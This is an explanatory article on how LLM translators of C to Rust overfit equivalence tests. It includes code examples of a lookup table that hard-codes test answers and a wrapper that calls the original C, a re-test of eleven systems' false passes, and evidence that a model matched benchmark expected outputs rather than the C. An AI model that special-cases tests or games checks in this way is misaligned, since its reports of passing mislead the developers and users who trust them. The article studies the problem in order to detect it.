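# Overfitting to equivalence tests in C-to-Rust translation by language models

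## How a translation loop uses tests as its pass signal

C-to-Rust translation rewrites C programs in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Large language models now write much of this Rust. Their first attempts often go wrong, so most systems put the model in a loop. The system runs the Rust and the original C on the same inputs, reports any differences to the model, and accepts the translation once it finds none. Because the loop tests only some inputs, it can accept a translation that overfits, meaning one that matches the C on those inputs but not on others. This can happen because the model made a mistake or because it wrote code to satisfy the tests.

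### Why compiling is not enough

C programmers manage memory by hand, and the language doesn't stop a program from reading past the end of an array or using memory it has already released, mistakes that attackers look for. Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor*, a proposal to rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, cites estimates that around 70% of the vulnerabilities in such code come from memory errors. The share varies between projects. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026), who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, counted only 14 avoidable memory mistakes among the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed that year. Rewriting old C by hand is slow and expensive. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a US defense department research program, aims to automate the job and match the quality of a skilled Rust developer's work.

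Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety by checking types and ownership (which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory), but it doesn't compare the translation with the original C, so code that compiles can still behave differently. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe how their tool at Intel translated about 112,000 lines of C from libgit2, a library that implements the version-control system Git, with compiler errors as the only feedback. The resulting Rust compiled and contained no `unsafe` code, which is exempt from some of the compiler's checks. The command `git help` worked, but `git blame` crashed immediately. One fault was a comparison that tested whether two values had the same memory address instead of the same contents, so it always returned false. The model had also left several file-system functions as stubs, which are empty placeholders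 that still compile.

### The repair loop

The translator is the model or agent that writes and revises the Rust, and the repair loop is the cycle of revision after a compiler error or a failed check. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) describe a simple example that they ran on 50 small C files, 30 of which were a company's internal automotive code.

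Their system starts with a two-sentence prompt that tells the model to translate the C and to keep all identifiers unchanged. Keeping the identifiers helps the later steps match functions across the two programs. The system compiles the answer with `rustc`, the Rust compiler, and runs `clippy`, a tool that flags questionable code. If either reports errors, the system sends the messages back to the model with the words "You made the following mistakes", and the model tries again.

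Once the Rust compiles, the system generates a harness, which is code that feeds the same inputs to both programs and compares their outputs. To build it, the system analyzes the original C function's parameters, return type and global variables. The harness assigns values to the parameters and global variables, calls the C function, calls the Rust function through Rust's foreign function interface (FFI, which lets code in one language call code in another), and converts between the two languages' types. The harness can have bugs too. If it leaves a global variable out of the comparison, a translation that sets that variable wrongly will pass.

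The input values come from a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs automatically, often steering them towards code not yet executed. A differential test runs the C and the Rust on the same input and compares their outputs. Weiss and colleagues count a crash against the translation only when the Rust fails and the C does not.

When the outputs differ, the fuzzer has found a counterexample, which the system returns to the model as it would a compiler error. The model revises its translation, and the new version starts again at the compiler. If the fuzzer reaches its time limit without finding a counterexample, the system records a successful translation. If five rounds pass without an acceptable version, it records a failure. Weiss and colleagues call the absence of a counterexample a strong indication of equivalence, though not a proof. They argue that a fuzzer can explore their small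 functions fairly thoroughly, but this argument weakens as programs grow.

Feedback helps. Weiss and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of five independent runs of GPT-4o mini, an older and small model, would succeed on a file. It was 69% without feedback, 78% after one round, and only 79% after three more. The chance of compiling rose from 88% to 100%. Most of the gap between 100% and 79% comes from Rust that compiled but didn't behave like the C, though it also includes a few files on which the fuzzing setup itself broke.

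Other systems keep this outline and change where the inputs come from. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, store tests in files that list the input, the setup and cleanup commands, and rules for ignoring trivial differences such as path names. Their system, ACToR, adds tests by searching for disagreements. When its translator runs out of retries, the loop continues with the latest Rust even if some tests still fail. Schesch and Ernst's system in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, named ACTOR but distinct from ACToR, has an agent write its own tests. For a library, these tests load the C and the Rust side by side and call the same functions in both. Arvinte and Cornelius's tool can also use tests during translation. It translates one function or data structure at a time, puts the Rust into the C codebase,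 runs the tests on the hybrid, and translates the piece again from scratch if a test fails.

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 translators that use language models and found that 25 run inputs inside the repair loop. Less formal projects also rely on tests. This fall's rewrites of curl had thousands of existing test cases, and Stenberg says the method is to convert the C and then "polish until the tests work".

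### The C as oracle, and where it stops being one

A differential test needs one side that is right by definition, called the oracle. Here the oracle is the original C, including its bugs. Schesch and Ernst prompt their translator to reproduce bugs in the C exactly rather than fix them.

Treating the C program as correct is a convention, and a mismatch alone does not show which program is at fault. Google used its Gemini model to port giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that decodes GIF images. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the team compared the two versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and fuzzed them for six days, or 200 million iterations. The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C, a mishandled edge case in decompression and an out-of-bounds memory write.

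Writing past the end of an array in C is undefined behavior, which means the language standard doesn't define what the program should do. The compiled program's behavior may then depend on the compiler, the libraries or the processor, so no Rust result can be called wrong. Among their own system's failures, Schesch and Ernst found a C program that wrote past the end of an array, one that passed the wrong type of variable to the input function `scanf`, and one that gave the number-reading function `atoi` a value too large for it.

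A careful harness discards such inputs. Hassnain counts a difference only if the C passes sanitizers (compiler-added run-time checks for bad memory accesses and undefined operations) under two compilers. The C must also give identical results at three optimization levels and with `char` set to either signed or unsigned. Li and colleagues use a lighter filter that compiles the C in two configurations and requires the same output from both. Without such a filter, the repair loop can lead the translator to change Rust that was already correct.

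### The goal and its stand-in

Li and colleagues state the problem compactly. Let `c` be the C program, `rs` the Rust translation, and `U` the safe universe, which is the set of all inputs that do not trigger a memory error in `c`. The visible tests, whose results the repair loop uses, start as a small finite set `T0`. For a single input `t`, the check `IsEq*(c, rs, t)` runs both programs and reports whether their external behavior matches, including printed output, error messages and changes to files. The goal, `IsEq(c, rs)`, is agreement everywhere in `U`:

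```
Goal:      IsEq*(c, rs, t) holds for every t in U
Stand-in:  IsEq*(c, rs, t) holds for every t in T0
```

Passing the tests, which stand in for equivalence, does not prove anything about the translation's behavior on inputs in `U` but outside `T0`. A fuzzer makes the tested set much larger, but the same limit applies to the inputs it doesn't try. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so 200 million distinct trials would cover roughly one in 90 billion of them.

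Testing works as well as it does because inputs fall into groups that a program treats alike, and one test from each group can be enough. But the groups depend on the Rust as well as the C. A translator may introduce a distinction that isn't in the C, and tests written for the C would cover it only by chance.

Held-out inputs, which the repair loop never used, give an estimate of how far the C and Rust programs agree beyond the visible tests. The generalization gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' baselines, a translator using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pass 15 starting tests for each of six small C programs. The same translations passed an average of 89.2% of separate validation tests, a gap of nearly 11 percentage points. Larger programs can fail in more places. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from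 C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports that a Rust version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, passes 8,268 (83.91%) of the 9,853 tests that the original C passes in a public conformance suite.

A positive gap points to overfitting, which means that agreement on the visible tests does not carry over to other inputs. Neither term implies intent. A translator can overfit by incorrectly recalling how a library function treats spaces, even if the tests had no influence on the error. The gap is a difference between two pass rates, so it is the same whatever caused the failures.

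### Four translations that pass the same tests

A small function is enough to show the difference between the goal and the stand-in. This C reads a number from a string and clamps it to the range 0 to 9:

```c
int clamp_digit(const char *s) {
    int n = atoi(s);
    if (n < 0) return 0;
    if (n > 9) return 9;
    return n;
}
```

The visible tests are `"3"`, `"12"` and `"-1"`, for which the C returns 3, 9 and 0. Suppose that the harness supplies only plain ASCII text. The library function `atoi` skips leading white space, accepts a plus or minus sign, reads digits until it meets something else, and returns 0 if it finds no digits. A faithful translation has to do the same:

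```rust
fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    let s = s.trim_start_matches([' ', '\t', '\n', '\x0B', '\x0C', '\r']);
    let (negative, digits) = match s.strip_prefix('-') {
        Some(rest) => (true, rest),
        None => (false, s.strip_prefix('+').unwrap_or(s)),
    };
    let mut n: i32 = 0;
    for b in digits.bytes().take_while(u8::is_ascii_digit) {
        n = (n * 10 + i32::from(b - b'0')).min(9);
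    }
    if negative { 0 } else { n }
}
```

Most Rust programmers would reach for the standard library's own number parser instead, which gives a much shorter function:

```rust
fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    s.parse::<i32>().unwrap_or(0).clamp(0, 9)
}
```

This parser version looks right and passes all three tests, but it returns 0 for `" 7"` where the C returns 7, because `str::parse` treats a leading space as an error and the code turns every error into 0. Number-reading mistakes like this one account for about half the defects that Hassnain found in ACTOR's released translations. Schesch and Ernst saw a similar mismatch, in which the C accepted any input that began with a legal number and the Rust reported an error. They consider the Rust behavior arguably better, but it still fails an equivalence test.

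A lookup table passes too:

```rust
fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    match s {
        "3" => 3,
        "12" => 9,
        "-1" => 0,
        _ => 0,
    }
}
```

Here nothing reads a number at all. The input `"5"` exposes it, since the C returns 5 and the table falls through to 0.

The last version is a wrapper that passes the string to the original C function and returns whatever comes back:

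```rust
use std::ffi::{c_char, c_int, CString};

unsafe extern "C" {
    #[link_name = "clamp_digit"]
    fn original(s: *const c_char) -> c_int;
}

fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    let s = CString::new(s).unwrap();
    unsafe { original(s.as_ptr()) }
}
```

A Rust wrapper that calls the original C will pass on any test input, because the harness is comparing the C with itself. Removing the C from the build reveals the wrapper, since the program no longer links.

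| Version | `"3"` | `"12"` | `"-1"` | `" 7"` | `"5"` | Build without the C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original C | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Faithful | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | works |
| Parser | 3 | 9 | 0 | **0** | 5 | works |
| Lookup table | 3 | 9 | 0 | **0** | **0** | works |
| Wrapper | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 | **fails** |

In Li and colleagues' notation, all four versions satisfy the stand-in. The parser version and the lookup table fail `IsEq(c, rs)`. The wrapper satisfies it but still runs the unsafe C. Besides equivalence, Li and colleagues require the translation to consist entirely of safe Rust, which rules out this wrapper because it needs `unsafe` to call the C.

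The measured gap depends heavily on which inputs the tester holds out. With `" 7"` and `"0"`, the parser version and the lookup table each get one of the two right, so both show a gap of 50 points, even though the parser version has an honest mistake and the table is a list of the answers. With `"5"` and `"8"`, the parser version shows no gap and the table shows a gap of 100 points. The wrapper shows no gap on any set of inputs.

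Even the faithful version can appear to fail. The string `"4294967295"` is too large for a C `int`, so `atoi` has undefined behavior. With the GNU C library on 64-bit Linux, it typically returns -1, which the C code then clamps to 0, while the faithful Rust returns 9. A harness that does not screen for undefined behavior would report a mismatch. This input need not cause a memory error, so a filter that checks only for memory errors can miss it. Hassnain excluded one such case by hand.

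The parser version is a missed error, an ordinary bug on inputs the tests do not cover. The lookup table is special-casing, code that recognizes tested inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. The wrapper is delegation, in which the Rust code calls the original C library or binary to do the work. The check itself can also cause a false pass if someone or something has weakened it, or if it is vacuous and never compares the two programs on any input that matters. Arvinte and Cornelius warn of this risk in their tool, where a single model call writes both the code that converts data between C and Rust and the tests for that code. In the clamp example, a harness that called the Rust function on both sides of the comparison would accept a version that returned 4 for every string.

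## How many wrong translations the systems' own checks accepted

Hassnain ran translations that research groups had released against the original C on new inputs, then looked up whether each group's own check had accepted them. The groups had released enough to test eleven systems, and the released translations from all eleven included wrong ones. Hassnain found 126 wrong translations in total, and the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of them.

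### What the systems report about their checks

Hassnain looked for systems in which a language model writes or repairs the Rust and whose papers report a success rate from an automated check. Of 69 candidates public by the end of October 2026, 34 qualified, including the 25 that run inputs inside the repair loop. A success rate for those 25 means little if it is measured on the inputs the loop used, because the loop had a chance to fix every failure those inputs reveal. Only six of the 25 report a result on held-out inputs, two of them for just a subset.

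Eight more systems run no inputs during repair, so every evaluation input is new to the translator. The remaining system, Heimdall, translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel and checks them symbolically, treating inputs as unknowns instead of running the programs on specific values. Heimdall is also the only system whose check was tested on translations known to be wrong. Without such a test, a high pass rate could come from good translations or from a check that rarely rejects anything.

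Eleven of the 34 systems come with both the original C and the Rust they produced, in a form that runs as ordinary software. Their checks differ widely. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) uses a fuzzer and, where possible, a model checker, which tries to cover all inputs up to some limit. It describes the result as Rust with "formal guarantees of correctness". *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, 2024) presents FLOURINE, which is built around a fuzzer that runs the source program and the Rust side by side. *RustAssure* (2025) relies on symbolic testing.

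Other systems use existing tests or tests their developers wrote. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) starts from the unsafe Rust that the rule-based converter C2Rust produces, has a model rewrite it piece by piece, and runs end-to-end tests after each piece. SACTOR, the system in *LLM-Driven Multi-step Translation from C to Rust using Static Analysis* (2025), embeds each translated piece in the original C program and tests the whole program. *His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of a project's tests pass. *AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a few example tests during translation and a larger set of generated tests afterwards. Translations by Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR have to pass a benchmark's hidden tests. The other three systems are Syzygy, RustMap and PtrTrans.

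### How the re-test worked

Hassnain built the C and the released Rust and ran both on the same inputs. Fixed scripts generated all but three of these inputs, without a language model. For functions that take integers, the scripts tested the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbors, and values in between. They ran command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files including empty, binary and large ones. For libraries, they made fixed sequences of calls.

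The harness compared everything a user or calling program could observe, such as return values, printed output, exit codes and written files. If a system's own check compared an output, Hassnain compared it no more strictly. A difference counted only if the C code passed Hassnain's screen for undefined behavior, so some failures that users would notice were excluded. For example, C2SaferRust's version of `uniq` crashes, but the crash did not count because the C code adds zero to a null pointer on every input it reads, which is undefined in the C17 standard.

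A single bug can produce thousands of differing outputs, so Hassnain counted defects instead. A defect is one mechanism in the Rust source that causes a wrong output or a crash where the C is well-defined, however many inputs trigger it. For each translation with a defect, Hassnain searched the system's released records for a verdict. If the records had none, Hassnain re-ran the documented check where possible. Hassnain then looked at whether the check had ever run an input that exposes the defect.

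The first pass produced 180 candidate defects, and 160 remained after exclusions. Twelve were excluded because they appeared only where the C code had undefined behavior or where the input broke a condition that the code's authors had documented. Narrower rules, such as one for values that the C standard leaves unspecified, excluded three more. Hassnain added those narrower rules after seeing the cases they cover, but they could only lower the count. Four other candidates were hangs or build failures, and one had no cause that Hassnain could confirm.

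An AI assistant did much of the sorting, grouping the differing cases into defects and assigning their classes and exclusions. Hassnain audited 12 of its decisions without seeing its labels. The two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample and on the class of eight. They disagreed twice about whether something should count, and one of those disagreements led to restoring an ACTOR defect that one of Hassnain's own narrower rules had excluded. Two disagreements in 12 is compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 2% to 48%, so the audit is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are overall.

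A labeling mistake could split one defect into two or put it in the wrong class, but this would affect the exact totals more than the central finding. Every counted defect has at least one input on which anyone can run the two programs and see them differ, and Hassnain confirmed each cause in the source. Build settings also made little difference. When Hassnain rebuilt 88 of the failures (all the crashes and the wrong outputs in integer code) with the other of Rust's two standard build profiles, 86 still differed from the C.

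### The counts

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Accepted by the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 (rejected all 6) |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 (no verdict on 13) |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no verdict |
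| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no verdict |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no verdict |
| **Total** | **986** | **126** | **86** |

About one translation in eight had a defect, but that share is not an error rate for the field. A translation in the table can be a whole compression program or a single short function, and 185 of FLOURINE's 286 only access one field of a data structure. Two systems, VERT and ACTOR, also account for 74 of the 86 false passes.

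Of the 160 defects, 93 were outright errors (wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs). Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs for which the C still has a defined result. In 12 cases the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C's behavior, and the last defect involved shifting a negative number. Outright errors appeared in 56 of the 86 accepted translations, so most were wrong even without counting the 54 defects on malformed or extreme inputs.

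For 81 of the 86 wrong translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. Some systems' checks ran only a few inputs. C2SaferRust's own check, for example, used 47 cases, while Hassnain ran its utilities on 8,574. VERT's released check could pass a translation without making any useful comparison. For three of the other five translations, the check did run an input that exposes the defect, but it compared only part of the result.

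### Errors that passed

One of VERT's exercises computes hexagonal numbers, which follow the formula n(2n − 1). The C applies the formula directly:

```c
int f_gold(int n) {
    return n * (2 * n - 1);
}
```

The released Rust, slightly condensed here, uses a loop:

```rust
fn f_gold(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut result = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        result += i * 2 - 1;
    }
    result
}
```

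The Rust loop adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The two functions agree at 0 and 1 and differ for every larger n, so almost any real test would have found the error. VERT's records nevertheless mark this function as passing both the fuzzer and the model checker. Hassnain found 47 other defective VERT translations that the records mark as passing the fuzzer, and 20 of those had also passed the model checker.

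C2SaferRust's `tail` has a bug that a user could hit within minutes. With the option `-c 3`, `tail` should print the last three bytes of a file. The Rust version reads the option but stores the result in a new local variable instead of the global one, so the rest of the program still counts lines. For a file with a, b, c and d on separate lines, the C version prints a line break, d and another line break, while the Rust version prints the lines b, c and d.

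The C2Rust version that the model started from behaved the same as the C here, so the model introduced the error while making the code safer. The system's log marks the rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain re-ran the system's tests, one failed because of this bug. The logged pass therefore doesn't match the code that the group released.

The third example comes from His2Trans. The C library `buffer` has a function that appends the first `len` bytes of a string:

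```c
int buffer_append_n(buffer_t *self, const char *str, size_t len)
```

The Rust version accepts the length and then ignores it:

```rust
pub fn buffer_append_n(
    b: &mut buffer_t,
    data: &[u8],
    _len: size_t,
) -> c_int {
    let len = data.len();
    // ...
```

Appending one byte of `"hello"` adds `"h"` in C and `"hello"` in Rust. The underscore in `_len` suppresses the compiler's warning about an unused parameter. Wang and colleagues report a 100% test pass rate on eight open-source projects, including this library, with 14 tests for `buffer`. None of the 14 calls `buffer_append_n`. The original project has a test for the function, and the released Rust fails it.

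ACTOR's errors are mostly milder, and many resemble the one in the parser version of `clamp_digit`. The Rust mishandles leading spaces and rejects `3.14`, where the C functions `scanf` and `strtol` read the integer 3. Of the 26 wrong translations that ACTOR counted as correct, 14 differ from the C only in how they read numbers. Nine others crash when the input is missing words or isn't valid UTF-8, the encoding that Rust strings require.

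Running more inputs doesn't help if the generator never produces one on which the two programs differ. Syzygy's one released translation, of the compression program Zopfli, passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters, according to its paper. That range excludes empty input, for which the C writes a final block and the Rust writes nothing.

### When the check did compare

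The checks that compared outputs in full usually rejected translations when their inputs exposed a defect. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of the inputs that ACTOR's benchmark had used and found defects only in translations the benchmark had already marked wrong. The comparison worked, so the 26 false passes came from cases the inputs did not cover.

FLOURINE's fuzzer rejected all six of the defective translations that Hassnain found among its released files. In one of them, the C packs four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting each to its own position. The Rust shifts the second byte before widening it:

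```rust
let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;
```

At that point `o2` is only eight bits wide, and `wrapping_shl` reduces a shift of eight to a shift of zero. The other bytes stay in place for the same reason, so the function just adds the four bytes together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337, while the C returns 775,475,992. The fuzzer logged this version as not equivalent, but the group released it among the successes. Twenty of the 286 files have this mismatch because each is an experiment's first attempt instead of the version the fuzzer later accepted. The release does not include the accepted versions, so Hassnain could not test them.

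AdaTrans uses two or three example tests per problem in its translation loop. Liu and colleagues then run the finished translation on 10 to 200 generated inputs and compare its output with the C program's. In one complete run on 104 programming-contest problems, nine translations passed the examples but failed this larger test, and Liu and colleagues concluded that these translations had overfit the examples. Hassnain later found nine defective translations in the release, only one of which had passed the larger test. That program crashes when n is 1, a value that none of the generated inputs contained.

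### Rust that follows the expected answers instead of the C

AdaTrans also has a few errors with a different origin. During repair, the system compares the Rust program's output with expected outputs recorded for each problem, rather than with output from running the C. Hassnain ran the C and found that its output differs from the recorded output for seven of the 100 problems whose translations build. A faithful translation of any of those seven programs would fail this comparison, and the system would ask the model to change correct code.

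Three of the nine defective AdaTrans translations match the recorded outputs instead of the C program's behavior. A programmer might prefer them if the recorded outputs are the contest's intended answers, but they are still wrong as translations. The mismatch suggests that the model changed the Rust to fit the examples, but does not prove it. These are well-known kinds of programming problem, so the model might have written the intended solution on its first attempt, before any test failed. Hassnain does not report at which round the difference appeared.

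Schesch and Ernst give clearer evidence from CRUST-Bench, a benchmark in which people wrote Rust interfaces and tests for 100 C repositories. They inspected 26 projects that ACTOR got right only when it could read the benchmark's tests. In 21 of them, the tests expected a value that no translator could have worked out from the C. For example, the C library Simple_Config prints a line break after each entry, but the Rust test requires the same text without one. When ACTOR had only the C, it reproduced the line break and failed the test. When it could also read the tests, it could match them even where they contradicted the C. In the other five, the tests exposed real translation bugs, which ACTOR then repaired.

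Both systems checked translations against something other than the original C code. More inputs of the same kind would have made this worse, since each wrong expected output adds a test that a translation can pass only by behaving differently from the C code.

### How far the counts reach

In seven systems, translations that passed the system's own checks did not reliably work on new inputs in the re-test. This does not establish that any model tailored its code to the tests, and for 28 of the 86 false passes, the translator could not have done so. ACTOR's 26 false passes were on tests that its agent never saw, and His2Trans produced the other two in a loop that does not run the code on any inputs.

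VERT's 48 are harder to classify because its records do not show whether the fuzzer generated new inputs or only replayed a saved collection, and most of the released exercises have no such collection. The remaining ten come from SACTOR, C2SaferRust, RustMap and AdaTrans. Most of the errors that Hassnain describes in these ten look like ordinary mistakes, such as `tail` storing an option in the wrong variable. A stub that returns true for every card, in a SACTOR translation of a poker program, is more suspicious, but even that could be a placeholder that the model never filled in.

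The study also has no control group, so it can't show whether repair against tests causes false passes. That would require having the same model translate the same programs with and without the repair loop, then running both sets of translations on the same held-out inputs. Hassnain had only the finished translations. C2SaferRust allows a partial before-and-after comparison, since its rule-based starting translation agreed with the C. That comparison shows that the model's rewriting introduced errors, but not whether testing between rewrites made them more or less common.

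Test feedback may well have prevented more errors than it hid. When Liu and colleagues removed AdaTrans's test feedback along with its two main repair aids, the share of problems solved fell from 81% to 47%. Removing either aid alone lowered it to about 70%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the missing test feedback may explain part of the extra drop, but they didn't test the system without the feedback alone.

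The sample leaves out the 23 systems without a usable release, which might be better or worse than the eleven it includes. Even among the eleven, the released files often differ from those behind the published success rate. SACTOR's headline translations are not in its release, and PtrTrans released its own Rust for one of 16 projects. Readers therefore can't correct a paper's success rate by subtracting the defects Hassnain found. The defect counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the harnesses missed between 9% and 80% of the bugs Hassnain planted to test them.

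Many of the translations came from models that are now old. Yang and colleagues used Claude-2, StarCoder and CodeLlama-2, and AdaTrans used a version of GPT-4o mini from July 2024. In November, Kim, Ryu and Hong had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark for *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026). They then had AI agents try to prove that each Rust program behaves like the C on every valid input, and a computer checked the proofs. They proved 486 of the translations correct and found three that were wrong. Seven used features that the method doesn't support, and for the other 23 the apparent counterexamples relied on undefined behavior in the C.

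The three wrong translations fail only in extreme conditions. One fails only on strings of more than four billion characters, and the other two differ from the C only when the computer runs out of memory. VERT's released translations included functions like the hexagonal one, which fails at n = 3. The two groups of programs overlap only partly, but the difference in errors is large enough to suggest that a newer model would have avoided most of VERT's errors.

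These programs average only 13 lines, however, and the problem persists with newer models on broader tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Wang and colleagues used, wrote Rust that ignored a length argument. Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with coding agents from 2026, and about a quarter of the ACTOR translations that Hassnain tested still differed from the C on some well-defined input.

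## Why repeated repair against the same tests produces false passes

Hassnain counted false passes in released translations but could not tell whether repair loops had caused them. A loop can cause them in two ways. It keeps the first version that passes, so every new attempt is another chance for a wrong version to pass by luck. The loop also gives the translator the input that failed, and the translator may correct the result for that input while leaving the underlying error in the code.

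### Selection

Suppose that a translation gives the wrong result on a fraction `p` of all inputs, and that the harness tries `n` inputs drawn at random. Each test misses the error with probability `1 − p`, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

```
P(a wrong translation passes) = (1 − p)^n
```

For `p = 0.01` and `n = 100` this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A translation that is wrong on one input in a hundred will usually fail a hundred tests. But if the loop produces `k` wrong translations, and each has its own independent chance of passing, then:

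```
P(at least one of k passes) = 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^n)^k
```

Although the tests catch most wrong translations, the chance that at least one of ten wrong translations passes is about 99%. The loop stops at the first pass, so ten wrong attempts are almost certain to produce a false pass.

How much repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass depends on how often each translation is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, the chance that any of the ten passes 100 tests is only about 0.03%. If each is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, a single translation already passes 90% of the time, so further attempts can add little. Selection raises the chance most between these extremes, where the tests reject most wrong translations but not all of them.

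More random tests work well against errors of this kind. At `p = 0.01`, it takes 459 tests to bring the chance of a false pass below 1% for one wrong translation, and 687 for ten. A fuzzer can run that many in moments. But the formula applies only if the tests come from the same range of inputs that users will supply. If the generator never produces an input that exposes the error, as with Syzygy and empty input, more tests don't help.

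A real loop produces correct translations as well as wrong ones. Let `q` be the chance that an attempt is correct and `f` the chance that a wrong attempt passes, and suppose that correct attempts always pass. Then:

```
Share of accepted translations that are correct = q / (q + f(1 − q))
```

This is a special case of a formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, which also covers checks that reject some correct answers. The number of attempts does not appear in it. Trying again raises the chance that the loop accepts something, but the accepted translation is no more likely to be correct. With `q` at 30% and `f` at 37%, the outcomes are:

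| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct translation | Accepts a wrong translation | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 26% | 44% |
| 2 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 5 | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | under 1% |

The pass rate rises from 56% with one attempt to 98% with five, but nearly half of that gain consists of false passes.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with a few tests each. They generated at least 200 answers per problem with each model, kept those that passed, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had more false passes among their accepted answers. For some, the share of accepted answers that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could match that rate. When they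 also penalized false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing. The models are old now, but the limit comes from the tests, so it applies to newer models too.

A better model raises `q`, which helps, but it may also raise `f`. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that tests accepted wrong answers from stronger models more often than those from weaker ones. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle.

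### Why real attempts are not independent

The 99% figure holds only if the ten wrong translations pass or fail independently. If all ten contain the same error and are run against the same tests, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a false pass falls back to 37%. Real repair loops are somewhere between these cases. A revision keeps most of the previous version's code, and a model that uses `str::parse` once will probably use it again when it starts over.

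Iyengar shows that repeated attempts can be far from independent. An older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A different model's success rates on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80 with the first model's, so adding it would help less than if the two were unrelated. These figures are for correct answers, but false passes can cluster in the same way, in which case ten attempts give a wrong translation fewer than ten independent chances to pass.

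When programs vary in difficulty, late passes are also less trustworthy than early ones. In a hypothetical set of programs, half are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct translation on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Wrong versions pass 37% of the time, as before. Of the translations accepted on the first attempt, 71% are correct. The share falls to 29% on the second attempt and 13% on the fifth, because by then almost all the easy programs have already passed. Stroebl and colleagues found in their data that problems that took more attempts were also more prone to false passes.

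In that example, each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. In a repair loop, the translator uses information from each failure, which may make a later version more likely to be correct or only more likely to pass the tests.

### Patching

A random test is informative because the translator produced its code without access to that test. Once the repair loop has reported the failing input, a pass on that input shows only that the translator could match one known answer.

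Take the parser version of `clamp_digit` from earlier, which returns 0 for `" 7"` where the C returns 7. Suppose that the harness reports this input. The narrowest possible repair adds a line for that string alone:

```rust
if s == " 7" { return 7; }
```

A more likely repair strips the spaces before parsing:

```rust
fn clamp_digit(s: &str) -> i32 {
    s.trim().parse::<i32>().unwrap_or(0).clamp(0, 9)
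}
```

This repair is sensible and fixes a whole group of inputs, but the code still returns 0 for `"7 apples"`, where the C reads the 7 and ignores the rest. The underlying mistake was assuming that Rust's parser accepts the same strings as `atoi`, and the reported input revealed only one consequence. If none of the visible test inputs has trailing text, the loop ends here with a pass.

A loop that reruns a fixed list of tests after each repair will accept any set of narrow repairs that together pass those tests. If a fuzzer instead searches for new inputs after every revision, a narrow repair also has to work on inputs the translator was never shown.

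### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered both problems a decade ago in automated program repair, where a tool changes a buggy program until its tests pass. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, made random edits to C programs by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program. It then kept and recombined the versions that passed more tests. Its edits were not based on any understanding of the failing input, so its false passes came mostly from selection.

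*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested the repair tool GenProg and a similar tool on 998 buggy student versions of six small assignments from an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the requirements and another that a tool generated to cover every branch of a correct solution. The repair tools used the instructor's tests, and the researchers held out the generated suite to evaluate the patches. GenProg's median patch passed all the tests the tool had used but only 75.0% of the held-out ones (the mean was 68.7%).

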